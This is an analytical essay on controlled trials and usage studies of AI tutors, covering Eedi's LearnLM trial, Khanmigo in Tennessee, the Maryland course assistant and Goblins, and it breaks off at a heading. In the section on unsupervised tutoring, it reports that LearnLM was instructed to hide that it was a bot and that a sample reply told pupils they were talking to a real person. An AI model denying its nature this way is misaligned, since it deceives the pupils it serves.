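The Harvard trial changed the place, pace and teacher at once. The trial by Google and Eedi came much closer to changing only who wrote the tutor's messages. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the results of this second trial, which ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

Whenever a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat. It randomly assigned 91 pupils to hints and the other 74 to chats. For each chat, it then randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the messages or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to draft them. The same 17 qualified teachers worked on both kinds of chat, and pupils saw the same screen in both.

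A tutor read every LearnLM draft before the pupil did, and could send it, edit it or replace it. The tutors sent 76.4 percent of the drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. In 3,617 drafts they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. These are the success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance:

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question right on second try | First question on next topic right |
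|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

A high score on the second try is weak evidence of learning. It is close to assisted performance, because the pupil had just discussed the same question with a tutor and had only three options left. LearnLM's instructions also included a sample message that sent the pupil back to select the answer.

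Performance on the next topic is a better test, because pupils had to answer a new question alone. Pupils tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors, with a plausible range of −1.4 to +12.4. Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM was better, so an advantage is likely, though it could be very small.

LearnLM's lead over written hints was larger, at 10.1 points, with a range of 4.6 to 15.4. This comparison is less reliable because pupils who cancelled a chat got a hint instead and were counted in the hint group, which may therefore have included more impatient pupils. The analysis also seems to treat repeated answers from one pupil as independent, so the range should probably be wider.

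Google and Eedi describe the AI-supported understanding as more durable, but they tested it with one multiple-choice question on the same day. A later exam could not have separated the effects of LearnLM from those of the human tutors, because the same pupils switched between them from chat to chat. Google and Eedi recommend that future trials give each pupil one kind of help for several months and use an outside test.

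### What changes without the supervising tutor

A pupil using LearnLM alone would have a different experience, because no tutor would edit its messages. At the trial's approval rate, a tutor would change about two messages in a chat of eight by more than a character or two. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, in 44.3 percent of cases. LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had found the answer, and tutors stepped in because pupils were getting frustrated and losing interest. Without a tutor to stop the questions, more pupils might have given up.

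Pupils may also have behaved differently, for example by trying harder, because they thought a teacher was reading their answers. LearnLM had instructions not to reveal that it was a bot, and one of its sample replies to rude pupils told them they were speaking to a real person. However, the consent process told pupils that tutors might rely on AI.

The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* presents the trial as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The trial can't show this, because LearnLM was always supervised. AI may well be reliable on its own for some learners, since the AI tutors in *StudentBench* worked without supervision and roughly matched human tutors. But those learners were adults in a paid study, who had more reason to put up with a tutor that asked too many questions.

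The supervised version of LearnLM still needs a teacher for every chat, although the tutors said it let them help more pupils at the same time. An unsupervised version would cost schools far less, but the Eedi trial didn't test it.

### AI advice for human tutors

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that only tutors see. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button and get three suggested replies to use, edit or ignore. The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 at FEV Tutor, a company that tutors by chat. The researchers randomly assigned tutors to work with or without the tool. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, who had scored below grade level in mathematics.

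The main result is how often pupils passed the exit ticket, a check on the day's topic that they must pass to move on. Pupils passed in 66 percent of sessions if their tutor had the tool and 62 percent if not. The gain was largest with the lowest-rated tutors, at 9 points. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 points for sessions in which tutors used the tool, which implies that tutors with access used it in under a third of their sessions (4 ÷ 14).

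Before seeing the data, the researchers had registered the end-of-year mathematics test, not exit tickets, as their main outcome. But the company matched pupils with different tutors from session to session, so pupils mostly had a mixture of tutors with and without the tool. That was a sensible reason to look at single sessions instead. The trial found a gain on the day of the session but no significant improvement on the end-of-year test.

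Wang and colleagues estimate what a full programme might add to that test. Thirty sessions with a 4-point higher pass rate would give 1.2 more passed exit tickets, and in earlier data each one went with a score 0.02 SD higher:

30 × 0.04 × 0.02 SD = 0.024 SD

This assumes that passing an exit ticket raises the later score, but pupils who pass more tickets may just be learning faster. An effect of 0.024 SD would be very hard to notice in a school, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year, and its effect adds to that of the human tutoring.

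Pupils rated their sessions about 4.8 out of 5 with or without the tool, so their ratings would not have revealed even the gain in exit tickets. The tool made tutors slightly more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. Only about 3 percent of messages did this, and the tool raised the odds by 10 percent, an increase of about 0.3 percentage points. The Stanford SCALE Initiative misreads this as an increase of 10 percentage points.

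### Study mode against web search

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) compares ChatGPT's study mode with web search, which many college students would otherwise use to study. Over 300 students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, and two others used slightly different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The results are intention-to-treat estimates.

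In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in relative terms, like a rise from 60 marks to 69. In neuroscience they did slightly better, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. OpenAI says technical problems reduced some students' study time, which may explain the weaker result. The microeconomics gain may be partly luck, and it is hard to compare with gains in other trials because OpenAI gives neither a margin of error nor a standard deviation. OpenAI was still analysing the data in March 2026.

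OpenAI switched off Google's AI summaries for the search group. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* did the same to get a clear contrast between search and chatbots, and accepted that students normally search differently. This is reasonable for measuring what AI adds, but it makes the comparison less useful to students whose search results now start with an AI answer.

The trial also lacked a group using ordinary ChatGPT, so any gains may have come from having a capable chatbot rather than from study mode's teaching style. OpenAI says its early results give it confidence that this style can improve learning, but in the experiment by Bassner and colleagues, a tutor designed for teaching did no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

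### Choosing the comparison group

A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor should look for a trial that compares the tutor with what its students would otherwise do. A usual-practice control provides this comparison. In the Tennessee trial, for example, the control grades kept their existing remedial sessions.

Usual practice can differ from an AI tutor in many ways, which weakens comparisons between them. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor, with students' normal revision for GCSE science, the exams English pupils usually take at 16. Students offered Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but Medly may also have led them to revise for longer, which would explain some of the gain. Also, 33 percent of the control group and 28 percent of the Medly group missed the final test, so the students who took it may not have been comparable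 across the two groups.

To measure the AI's own effect, researchers need a comparison group that spends the same time on the same exercises without it. Potkalitsky cites a trial by Yaylali and Mehta (2025) that compared Khanmigo with Google search and with paper materials. All three groups learned, with no significant differences between them.

A trial can include both kinds of comparison. Suppose Ines's school finds that classes using an AI tutor finish 0.25 SD ahead of classes with their usual homework, but only 0.05 SD ahead of classes that get the tutor's exercises with written hints. The school could then get most of the benefit from the exercises and written hints, without the tutor.

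The comparison group also needs a good version of the alternative. The human tutors on Eedi were experienced teachers, but they had to tutor by typing. An AI that matches them in a trial might not match the same teachers sitting beside a pupil, where they could hear her hesitate and see her working.

### When developers test their own tutors

People with a stake in the product helped run all four of these trials. Google, Eedi and OpenAI tested their own products, and Kestin built the tutor he compared with his own class. Rose Wang, who co-led the Tutor CoPilot trial, worked part-time for the tutoring company, though the other researchers declared no competing interests.

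Developers have some advantages over outsiders in running these trials. Only someone with control of the platform could have randomised each Eedi chat and recorded every edit to a draft. Kestin knew the course well enough to write detailed instructions for each lesson. An outsider with a poorly configured tutor might have found no benefit and blamed the technology.

Developers making many small choices in their own favor, such as which alternative to test against or which number to put in the summary, is a greater danger than developers inventing results. Such choices may help explain why Wolf, Morrison and colleagues found larger effects in evaluations that developers ran or paid for. The summary of the Eedi trial gives LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors without its range, although the full report includes the range, the five errors and the model's instructions.

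OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its neuroscience result, but it also responded to the mixed findings by proposing its own learning measures. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. Wang and colleagues disclosed that they had changed their main outcome and found no significant gain on the original one. They had registered their plan in advance, so outsiders can check the change.

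## Long trials in ordinary schools and universities

A school that adopts an AI tutor will use it for months, through cancelled lessons and staff absences, with students who didn't volunteer for a study. Until recently, almost no good evidence existed on how AI tutors perform under those conditions. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality test of AI tools with students in American schools.

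Four trials now come closer to real adoption. They tested Khanmigo for two years in Tennessee, a course assistant for a semester at the University of Maryland, Microsoft Copilot for six weeks in Nigeria, and a WhatsApp tutor called Rori for eight months in Ghana. The main results range from a loss of 0.37 SD to a gain of 0.36 SD, but much of that spread is probably due to factors other than the AI.

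### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Middle-school students in Hamilton County who are behind in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In a trial across 18 schools from 2024 to 2026, Khan Academy with Khanmigo replaced the usual content of these sessions in 28 randomly chosen grades, and another 25 grades served as controls.

Khan Academy used each student's latest score on MAP, the district's regular mathematics test, to choose exercises at the right level. Teachers in the control grades carried on as before, which included using other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the program replaced other remedial work without adding teaching time.

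Oreopoulos and Low found that students with the program practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but schools lost sessions to assemblies, testing and absences. Half an hour is still close to what Khan Academy recommends and far more than most students do when practice is voluntary.

In the first year the program raised MAP scores by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the second year it raised them by 0.08 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The plausible range for the second-year effect was roughly zero to 0.17 SD. Students practised for almost twice as many hours in the second year (10.8 against 5.7), which may explain the improvement, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. Over both years the effect was about 0.06 SD per school year.

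It's unclear whether any of the gains lasted. Students who had the program in the first year were only 0.005 SD ahead the following autumn, but their original gain was too small to tell whether it had faded.

MAP scores determine which exercises Khan Academy sets, so the practice may prepare students better for MAP than for other tests. The state mathematics test will provide a useful check on this. Oreopoulos and Low registered it in advance as a second main outcome, but in August 2026 they were still waiting for final results.

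### Students who leave the remedial group

Students leave the remedial sessions when their scores improve enough, and by the final term 40 percent of the students in the analysis had left. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis even though they no longer used Khanmigo in the sessions. This lowers the measured effect, but dropping them would have been worse because it would have excluded students whose scores had improved.

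Suppose the five students who respond best to a program improve enough to leave their group of 20, while only two students leave a comparable control group of 20. Comparing the remaining 15 students with the remaining 18 would make the program look weak, because it would leave out the students the program helped most. There was a slight sign of this in Tennessee. Among students still in the sessions, those with Khanmigo had started the term 0.09 SD behind the control students. In the full sample, the gap was only 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance.

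The larger figure of 0.14 SD comes from scaling up the second-year effect. On average, students in the program grades spent 61 percent of that year's terms in the remedial sessions:

0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

This assumes that students gained nothing from the program in the terms after they left. If they were still benefiting from what they had practised earlier, the effect of a full year's participation would be smaller than 0.14.

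Khan, who relies on the 0.14 figure, wrongly says the researchers "isolated only the students who stayed" in the sessions for the entire second year. Doing so would have created the unfair comparison described above. The trial also didn't test his suggestion that the effect might have been larger if the students who left had stayed and kept improving at the same rate.

Khan is right, though, that outperforming a control group that uses the district's existing software is harder than outperforming one that uses none, and more relevant to a district deciding what to buy. The licence costs about $15 per student per year, and the district was already paying for the staff and the sessions. Intensive human tutoring has larger effects, of 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year, but costs several thousand dollars per student. Even a gain of 0.08 SD could therefore be good value, if a district without a research team's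 support can get students to practise as much.

### How much Khanmigo contributed

The program grades got new exercises, automatic placement, a more uniform routine and an AI tutor at once. The study would have needed a third set of grades, with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo, to separate their effects.

Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, summarizes the study as having "found no extra benefits from AI", which is a stronger claim than the trial can support. Oreopoulos and Low say only that practice probably explains most of the gain, and their three reasons for this aren't equally good.

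The best explanation is that students hardly used the tutor. Khan Academy supplied message records for 563 students in the second year. The median student sent Khanmigo a message on a third of the days they practised, and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages in the conversation.

Only 14.5 percent of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, 13 percent were things like "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off-task. Some of the bare answers may have involved real thought, since a question like "What is 6 times 8?" only calls for "48". But students seldom asked the tutor about what confused them, which is where it should have had the biggest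 advantage over prewritten hints.

Another reason is that the gains match what Khan Academy practice seems to achieve without AI. Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated that an hour of practice raises MAP scores by 0.0047 SD in the average classroom, and by 0.0086 SD in classrooms that are especially good at turning practice into mastered skills. At those rates, the 10.8 hours that students practised in the second year would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the trial found a gain of 0.08 SD.

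That does not rule out a small contribution from Khanmigo. Eames and colleagues found lower returns for weaker students, but the students here, all in remedial sessions, gained almost as much per hour as students in the most efficient classrooms. Close supervision could explain this, as could a small benefit from the tutor.

The weakest reason comes from comparing students within the program. Those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but among students who had mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better. If a chat helps a student master percentage changes, though, its benefit is already included in her count of mastered skills, so comparing her with students who have the same count hides that benefit. Without adjusting for the number of skills mastered, more chatting was associated with slightly higher scores, though more motivated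 students may have chatted more.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, with no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. It has since redesigned the tutor to take part in practice without being asked. The Tennessee result is therefore good evidence about adding an optional chat to supervised practice, but weak evidence about what students would learn if they talked to the tutor regularly.

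### The Maryland course assistant

The University of Maryland built an AI assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 students. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study first, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors.

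The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly chose 15 to have the assistant on their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using slides, readings and video transcripts that the instructor had selected. Instructors could switch it from giving direct answers to guiding students toward them, but only two of the 15 were using that mode at the end of the term.

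Where instructors taught sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant finished with grades 0.37 SD lower, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. They were also active on the course website on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and took part less in its quizzes, discussions and assignments (−0.90 SD). A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a less certain drop in grades of 0.29 SD across all the courses. If access made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur somewhat less than one time in ten.

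These numbers are alarming for an assistant that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever tried. About 40 percent of those who tried it had just one session.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such light use should have produced an effect near zero. The arithmetic supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, and take-up was about the same in the matched courses, each user must have lost

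0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

This effect is larger than the gain Bloom claimed for a full-time human tutor, and it would have to come from a chatbot that many users opened only once. If the fall in grades is real, most of it must have occurred among students who never used the chatbot.

That is possible. The instructors received suggested talking points and weekly emails about usage, and some may have changed how they taught or answered questions. A blog post by L O L G O P (2026), *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, says grades fell among non-users too, and suggests that an official assistant made relying on AI seem more acceptable. Students in both groups could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, and an official assistant might have led some of them to use those tools more. Such an effect would come from the university's decision to offer the assistant, not from being tutored by it.

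A more ordinary explanation is chance differences between instructors. The trial had thousands of students, but the researchers randomised instructors, and there were only 15 in each group. Some instructors grade more generously than others. These differences would nearly cancel out across hundreds of instructors, but with only 30, and fewer still in the same-course comparison, a few strict graders in one group could produce much of the gap.

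The same problem affects the participation figures. A class that takes weekly quizzes on the course website will have far more recorded participation than one that takes the same quizzes on paper, even if both classes work equally hard. A fall of 0.90 SD could mean that students withdrew from the course, or that the instructors with the assistant happened to put fewer activities online.

### What a course grade measures

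Final grades are a poor measure of learning when different instructors award them, although they are easy to collect and are what students and employers see. Without a common exam like the Air Force Academy's, one instructor's B may require as much knowledge as another's A, and an instructor who grades on a curve may give roughly the same average no matter how much the class has learned.

Grades also include things other than knowledge. Suppose 20 percent of a grade is for online participation and the rest is for exams. If students' participation marks fall by 10 points, their final grades fall by 2 points even if their exam results don't change. If final grades have an SD of 10 points, that is a loss of 0.2 SD. The Maryland fall in participation could therefore have lowered grades without lowering what students knew.

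The error can go the other way if AI raises homework marks while students learn less, as seems to have happened in the Chinese county. There is little sign of this in Maryland, where Liu and colleagues found no improvement in homework scores. A short exam without AI would have been much more informative if all sections of a course had taken the same one and the marker hadn't known which sections had the assistant.

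Some of the descriptive findings are more reliable than the effect on grades. Of the requests students sent, 73.8 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 percent for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7 percent for feedback on the student's own work. Users were more likely than non-users in the same courses to say they had asked their instructors fewer questions. This doesn't show that the assistant replaced those questions, because students who prefer not to approach an instructor may have been keener to try it.

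Liu and colleagues also estimate that first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, lost more than twice as much as other students. A university should take that possibility seriously, but the estimate depends on the same grades from the same few instructors.

Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university has put the wider rollout on hold. Rice, also a co-author of the study, told her that it had produced no clear findings. The pause is reasonable. With 15 percent of students using the assistant, the trial couldn't have detected a useful benefit. If every user had gained 0.3 SD, the average across all students with access would have risen by only 0.045 SD.

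### Extra lessons in Nigeria and Ghana

The best-known trial in Nigeria gave students extra lessons as well as AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025), a World Bank working paper, tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary-school students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Students in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI.

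The effect on English alone, the programme's main subject, was 0.23 SD. This is the fairer figure because students outside the programme had much less reason to know about AI.

The World Bank paper equates the 0.31 SD gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that students normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year. The equivalent in years is large partly because students in these schools normally learn so little. In a school where students learn twice as much in a year, the same gain would equal about 0.75 to 1 year of schooling.

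Potkalitsky points out that teachers led the sessions and guided students in using Copilot. The gains were largest for girls and for students who started with higher scores, so the programme may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker students even while helping both.

Students in the comparison group had no extra English lessons. The trial therefore shows that six weeks of after-school teaching with Copilot was better than no after-school teaching, which is useful for a government deciding whether to fund the programme. The trial did not test whether Copilot was better than a teacher using a textbook for the same hours.

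Rori, the tutor tested in Ghana, teaches mathematics over WhatsApp, so students can use it on a basic phone. When a student gets a question wrong, Rori first gives a hint and shows the worked solution only if she is still stuck, according to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*.

Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori with about 1,000 students in grades 3 to 9 at 11 schools. Students in the Rori schools had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months, on top of their normal mathematics lessons. Their scores grew by about 0.36 SD more than those of students in the other schools.

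That is a much larger effect than Khanmigo had, but the students also got much more extra practice. Two half-hour sessions a week for eight months is a little over 30 hours if none were cancelled, so the gain was about 0.01 SD per scheduled hour. In Tennessee it was about 0.008 SD per hour of practice. The tests and students were too different for a precise comparison, and the Ghanaian students probably missed some sessions. Still, Rori's larger effect isn't by itself evidence that it is a much better tutor than Khanmigo.

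As in Maryland, the number of students makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There were only 11 schools, and each school either had Rori or didn't, so one unusually good headteacher or one disrupted school year could noticeably change the result.

### Why the results differ

The four trials tested different changes to students' education, as well as different AI tools:

| Place | What the AI group got | What the comparison group got | Measure | Effect |
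|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Khan Academy and Khanmigo in existing sessions | Usual remedial sessions, mostly with other software | District mathematics test | 0.06 SD per year |
| Maryland | Optional assistant on the course website | Same or similar courses without it | Final grade | −0.37 SD in matched courses, −0.29 SD overall |
| Nigeria | Teacher-led after-school sessions with Copilot | No after-school sessions | English questions on the programme's test | 0.23 SD |
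| Ghana | Two extra sessions a week with Rori | Usual mathematics lessons | Growth in mathematics scores | 0.36 SD |

The two large gains came from trials in which students got extra teaching time and the comparison group didn't. Khanmigo replaced other practice, so it had to be better than that practice to show a gain. The Delhi trial of Mindspark also added teaching time and found similar gains without a chatbot.

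AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a trial in which software that chose problems to suit each student raised scores on a handwritten exam by 0.15 SD without extra teaching time.

Getting students to use an AI tutor matters too. Schools in Tennessee, Nigeria and Ghana set aside time for the software, whereas Maryland students had to choose to open the assistant and could just as easily open ChatGPT. But scheduled time doesn't guarantee tutoring, since the Tennessee students practised as required and mostly ignored Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial of a reading platform in which human helpers increased use without raising achievement.

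Differences in method can also make two results look more contradictory than they are. Barshay contrasts the Maryland trial with another study by Liu, of a mathematics tutor called Goblins that teachers used with about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half the students reached that level, a much higher take-up than in Maryland. But the study did not randomise who used Goblins, so the more active students may have been more motivated from the start. The Maryland estimate covers everyone with access, including the 85 percent who never used the assistant. A similar comparison of users with non-users might have made the Maryland assistant look much better.

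For a school that already has supervised practice sessions, the Tennessee trial is the best guide, and it suggests a gain of less than 0.1 SD from switching to this kind of program. A school that can add an hour or two a week might reasonably hope for more. Before giving that time to an AI tutor, it should consider what a teacher or ordinary practice software could achieve in the same hours, which neither the Nigerian nor the Ghanaian trial tested.

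## Usage records and novelty effects

Year-long trials are rare, but AI tutors record who used them, when and for how long. Developers call this recorded use "engagement". They can match it to test scores and report how much better the regular users did. Such reports cost little to produce and often cover thousands of students, but they are easy to misread as evidence that the tutor raised scores. Regular users differ from other students in ways that would affect their scores even without the tutor.

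### The five percent problem

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) lists gains reported for four popular mathematics practice programs: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. Each figure covers only students who used the program as recommended. For Khan Academy that meant at least 30 minutes a week, which only 4.7 percent of the students in its 99-district study did. Holt says the share was similarly low for the other programs.

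If Khan Academy caused the whole gain of 0.26 SD in those students and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all the students would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 SD, which is too small for any district to notice. American rules on federal money for low-performing schools don't guard against this. They require evidence from at least 300 students, but 300 regular users meet that requirement whether they come from a group of 400 or of 6,000.

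The regular users might also have done just as well without the program. Imagine software that teaches nothing at all. Motivated students use it more, and they also get better scores because they listen in class and finish their homework. If motivation has a correlation of 0.5 with use and 0.6 with later scores, and nothing else connects the two, then use and scores will have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On a bell curve, the top 5 percent of users are on average 2.06 SD above the mean in how much they use the software. Their scores will therefore be above the mean by

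2.06 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62 SD

So useless software would seem to have more than twice the effect of anything on Holt's list. Developers usually adjust for earlier test scores, which removes some of this gap, but not the part due to, for example, students who have just decided to take mathematics seriously. If usage still has a correlation of only 0.1 with the adjusted scores, the top 5 percent of users will be about 0.2 SD ahead, close to the published gains.

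Heavy and light users differ in more than motivation. A Harvard study of DreamBox found that use depended more on what teachers and schools did than on what students preferred, so heavy use may partly be a sign of a well-organised teacher. Some programs also suit students who are already doing well. Stacy Marple, a researcher at WestEd, watched a seventh-grader click on each answer in turn because she didn't understand an instruction to "isolate the variable" and couldn't look it up in the program.

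With AI tutors, the bias can also go the other way, because struggling students may ask for more help. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed students learning to write mathematical proofs. Among students with the same midterm score, those who rated their ability one point higher sent the chatbot 39 percent fewer messages. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the next exam, even after adjusting for confidence and midterm score. The chatbot may have done some harm, but students who began to struggle after the midterm would also have asked more questions and scored worse.

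*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) also found that weaker and less confident students used an AI tutor more. Exam scores did not differ significantly between the group that had the tutor and a control group, but someone looking only at the usage records might have concluded that the tutor was harmful.

Even a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), cybersecurity students who actively used an AI tutor got almost exactly the same grades as those who barely used it. The tutor may have had no effect, or it may have helped weaker students catch up.

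### The Goblins study

The October 2026 study of Goblins in Arizona has the same difficulty. Students who solved at least two problems a week finished 0.11 SD ahead of similar students, and whether students used the tutor depended partly on their teachers. Barshay reports that the district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some assigned it to whole classes and others skipped it.

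That makes it hard to guess which way the result is biased. Giving the tutor mainly to weaker students would lower the users' scores. But the study measured use by problems solved, not minutes spent, and students who are good at mathematics solve more problems in the same time. About half the students reached two problems a week. If use follows a bell curve, the half who used the tutor more averaged 1.6 SD more use than the other half. A leftover correlation of only 0.07 between use and scores would then produce the whole 0.11 SD (1.6 × 0.07), even if students learned nothing from Goblins.

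The amount of practice is another reason for caution. The company behind Goblins says two problems take about five minutes. At the rates Eames and colleagues estimated for Khan Academy, a gain of 0.11 SD would take 13 to 23 hours of practice, or roughly 20 to 40 minutes a week over a 36-week school year. Many regular users did more than two problems, but only 6 percent of all students used Goblins for half an hour a week. Either students learn much more per hour with Goblins than with Khan Academy, which is possible, or part of the gap comes from who used it.

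The company's claims go much further. In *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, Altman criticises companies that build their headlines on the top 5 percent of users. He says that 55 percent of Goblins students reached a gain of 0.26 SD, compared with 4.7 percent for Khan Academy. In its report on the district, Goblins makes the weaker claim that 55 percent reached the level of use linked to such gains, which a student can do without gaining anything. About 6 percent of Goblins students met Khan Academy's standard of half an hour a week, hardly more than Khan Academy's 4.7 percent.

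Goblins' advertisement *For district leaders wanting higher math scores* promises "nearly TWO grade levels" of growth in a year with 20 to 30 minutes of use a week. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, equated the study's 0.11 SD effect with about three extra months of learning. The advertised figure may come from the company's own analysis, in which students who did ten problems a week grew at 1.8 times the national average. They also grew at 1.6 times the rate of classmates who didn't use Goblins, so those classmates must have grown at about 1.1 times the national average without the product.

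I would not dismiss the tutor on this evidence.

 Getting half of a district's students to do even a little regular practice is unusual, and Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

### Word problems and graphs before and after ChatGPT

Usage records are more informative when they contain a comparison that students didn't choose. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, McGraw Hill's mathematics practice platform, to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem has no text to paste because she has to read a plot and move things around on the screen.

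If students began handing their work to chatbots after ChatGPT's release, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems. Changes that affected both kinds of problem equally, such as a weaker year group, would cancel out. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, and estimated these changes over the eleven quarters after the release:

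| Students | Time on word problems, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | 9% lower |
| High school | 31% lower |
| College | 27% lower |

The age pattern fits, since older students do more of their work alone and have easier access to chatbots. But less time doesn't necessarily mean less learning, because chatbots might have explained word problems so well that students got faster at them.

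To test this, the researchers used the ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. When nobody supervised the test, time on word problems fell by about 12 percent relative to graph problems. Under supervision it didn't change, though students who had really become faster should have been faster on the supervised test too.

The researchers also used the placement test to measure knowledge. The software chooses most questions to suit the student, but it assigns about one in 30 regardless of how she is doing, and the researchers used only those. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, which would lower the share of students answering correctly from 60 percent to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise that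 share from 60 percent to about 74 percent.

These estimates assume that word and graph problems would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT. The trends in study time were not quite parallel beforehand, because older students were already getting slightly slower at word problems. Adjusting for this makes the later fall in study time larger, at 36 percent for college students and 37 percent for high school students. The study also assumes that students couldn't give graph problems to a chatbot. Some chatbots can now read images, so the estimates may be too small. ALEKS added no AI tutoring during the period, which rules out one other explanation.

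The finding about knowledge is much less certain. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the odds could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The records start in mid-2020, so the "before" years are pandemic years. The students who took the placement test were also a different population from those whose practice was timed, and nobody can trace an individual student's copying to her later mistakes.

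Rismanchian and colleagues argue that they can find no explanation other than AI use for why performance fell under supervision and rose without it. But the two changes could have separate causes. Students pasting test questions into a chatbot would explain the rise, while weaker reading after school closures, for example, might have made word problems harder and caused the fall. Copying during practice is still the simplest explanation, and it is consistent with the losses in the Turkish trial.

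Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, though the result is awkward for the company. ALEKS uses a student's answers to determine what she has mastered, so it may now be giving her credit for a chatbot's work. The same could happen with any AI tutor that counts problems solved, because a student can paste its exercises into ChatGPT.

### Novelty and short studies

Students may also work harder with a tool because it is new. Richard Clark argued in 1983 that people give a new medium extra effort and attention, learn more for a while, and go back to normal once it is familiar. Researchers running a short experiment would mistake the results of that extra effort for an effect of the medium.

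Clark's evidence included a review by James Kulik and colleagues of computer-based teaching in secondary schools. The average effect was 0.56 SD in studies of up to four weeks, 0.30 SD in those of five to eight weeks, and 0.20 SD in longer ones. Novelty would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between short and long studies. For example, short studies tend to use narrow tests, which produce larger effects whether or not the software is new.

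Goblins reports a gain of 0.20 SD from an eight-week study without random assignment, compared with 0.11 SD for regular users in the year-long study. The two studies had different students and designs, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to novelty. The company also says the eight-week gain is about ten times that of a typical mathematics tool. It gets this figure by scaling a typical yearly effect of 0.10 SD down to eight weeks (0.10 × 8 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.02), which assumes that gains build up evenly through the year. If Goblins' gains did, 0.20 SD in eight weeks would become 0.90 SD in 36, and no result in the year-long study is close to that.

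A trial can control for novelty by giving both groups the same new tool. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned them to practice problems in a fixed order or problems chosen to suit each student. Because both groups had the chatbot, its novelty can't explain the 0.15 SD gain that AEI cites from this trial, but the trial also can't measure the effect of the chatbot itself.

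### How use changes over a term

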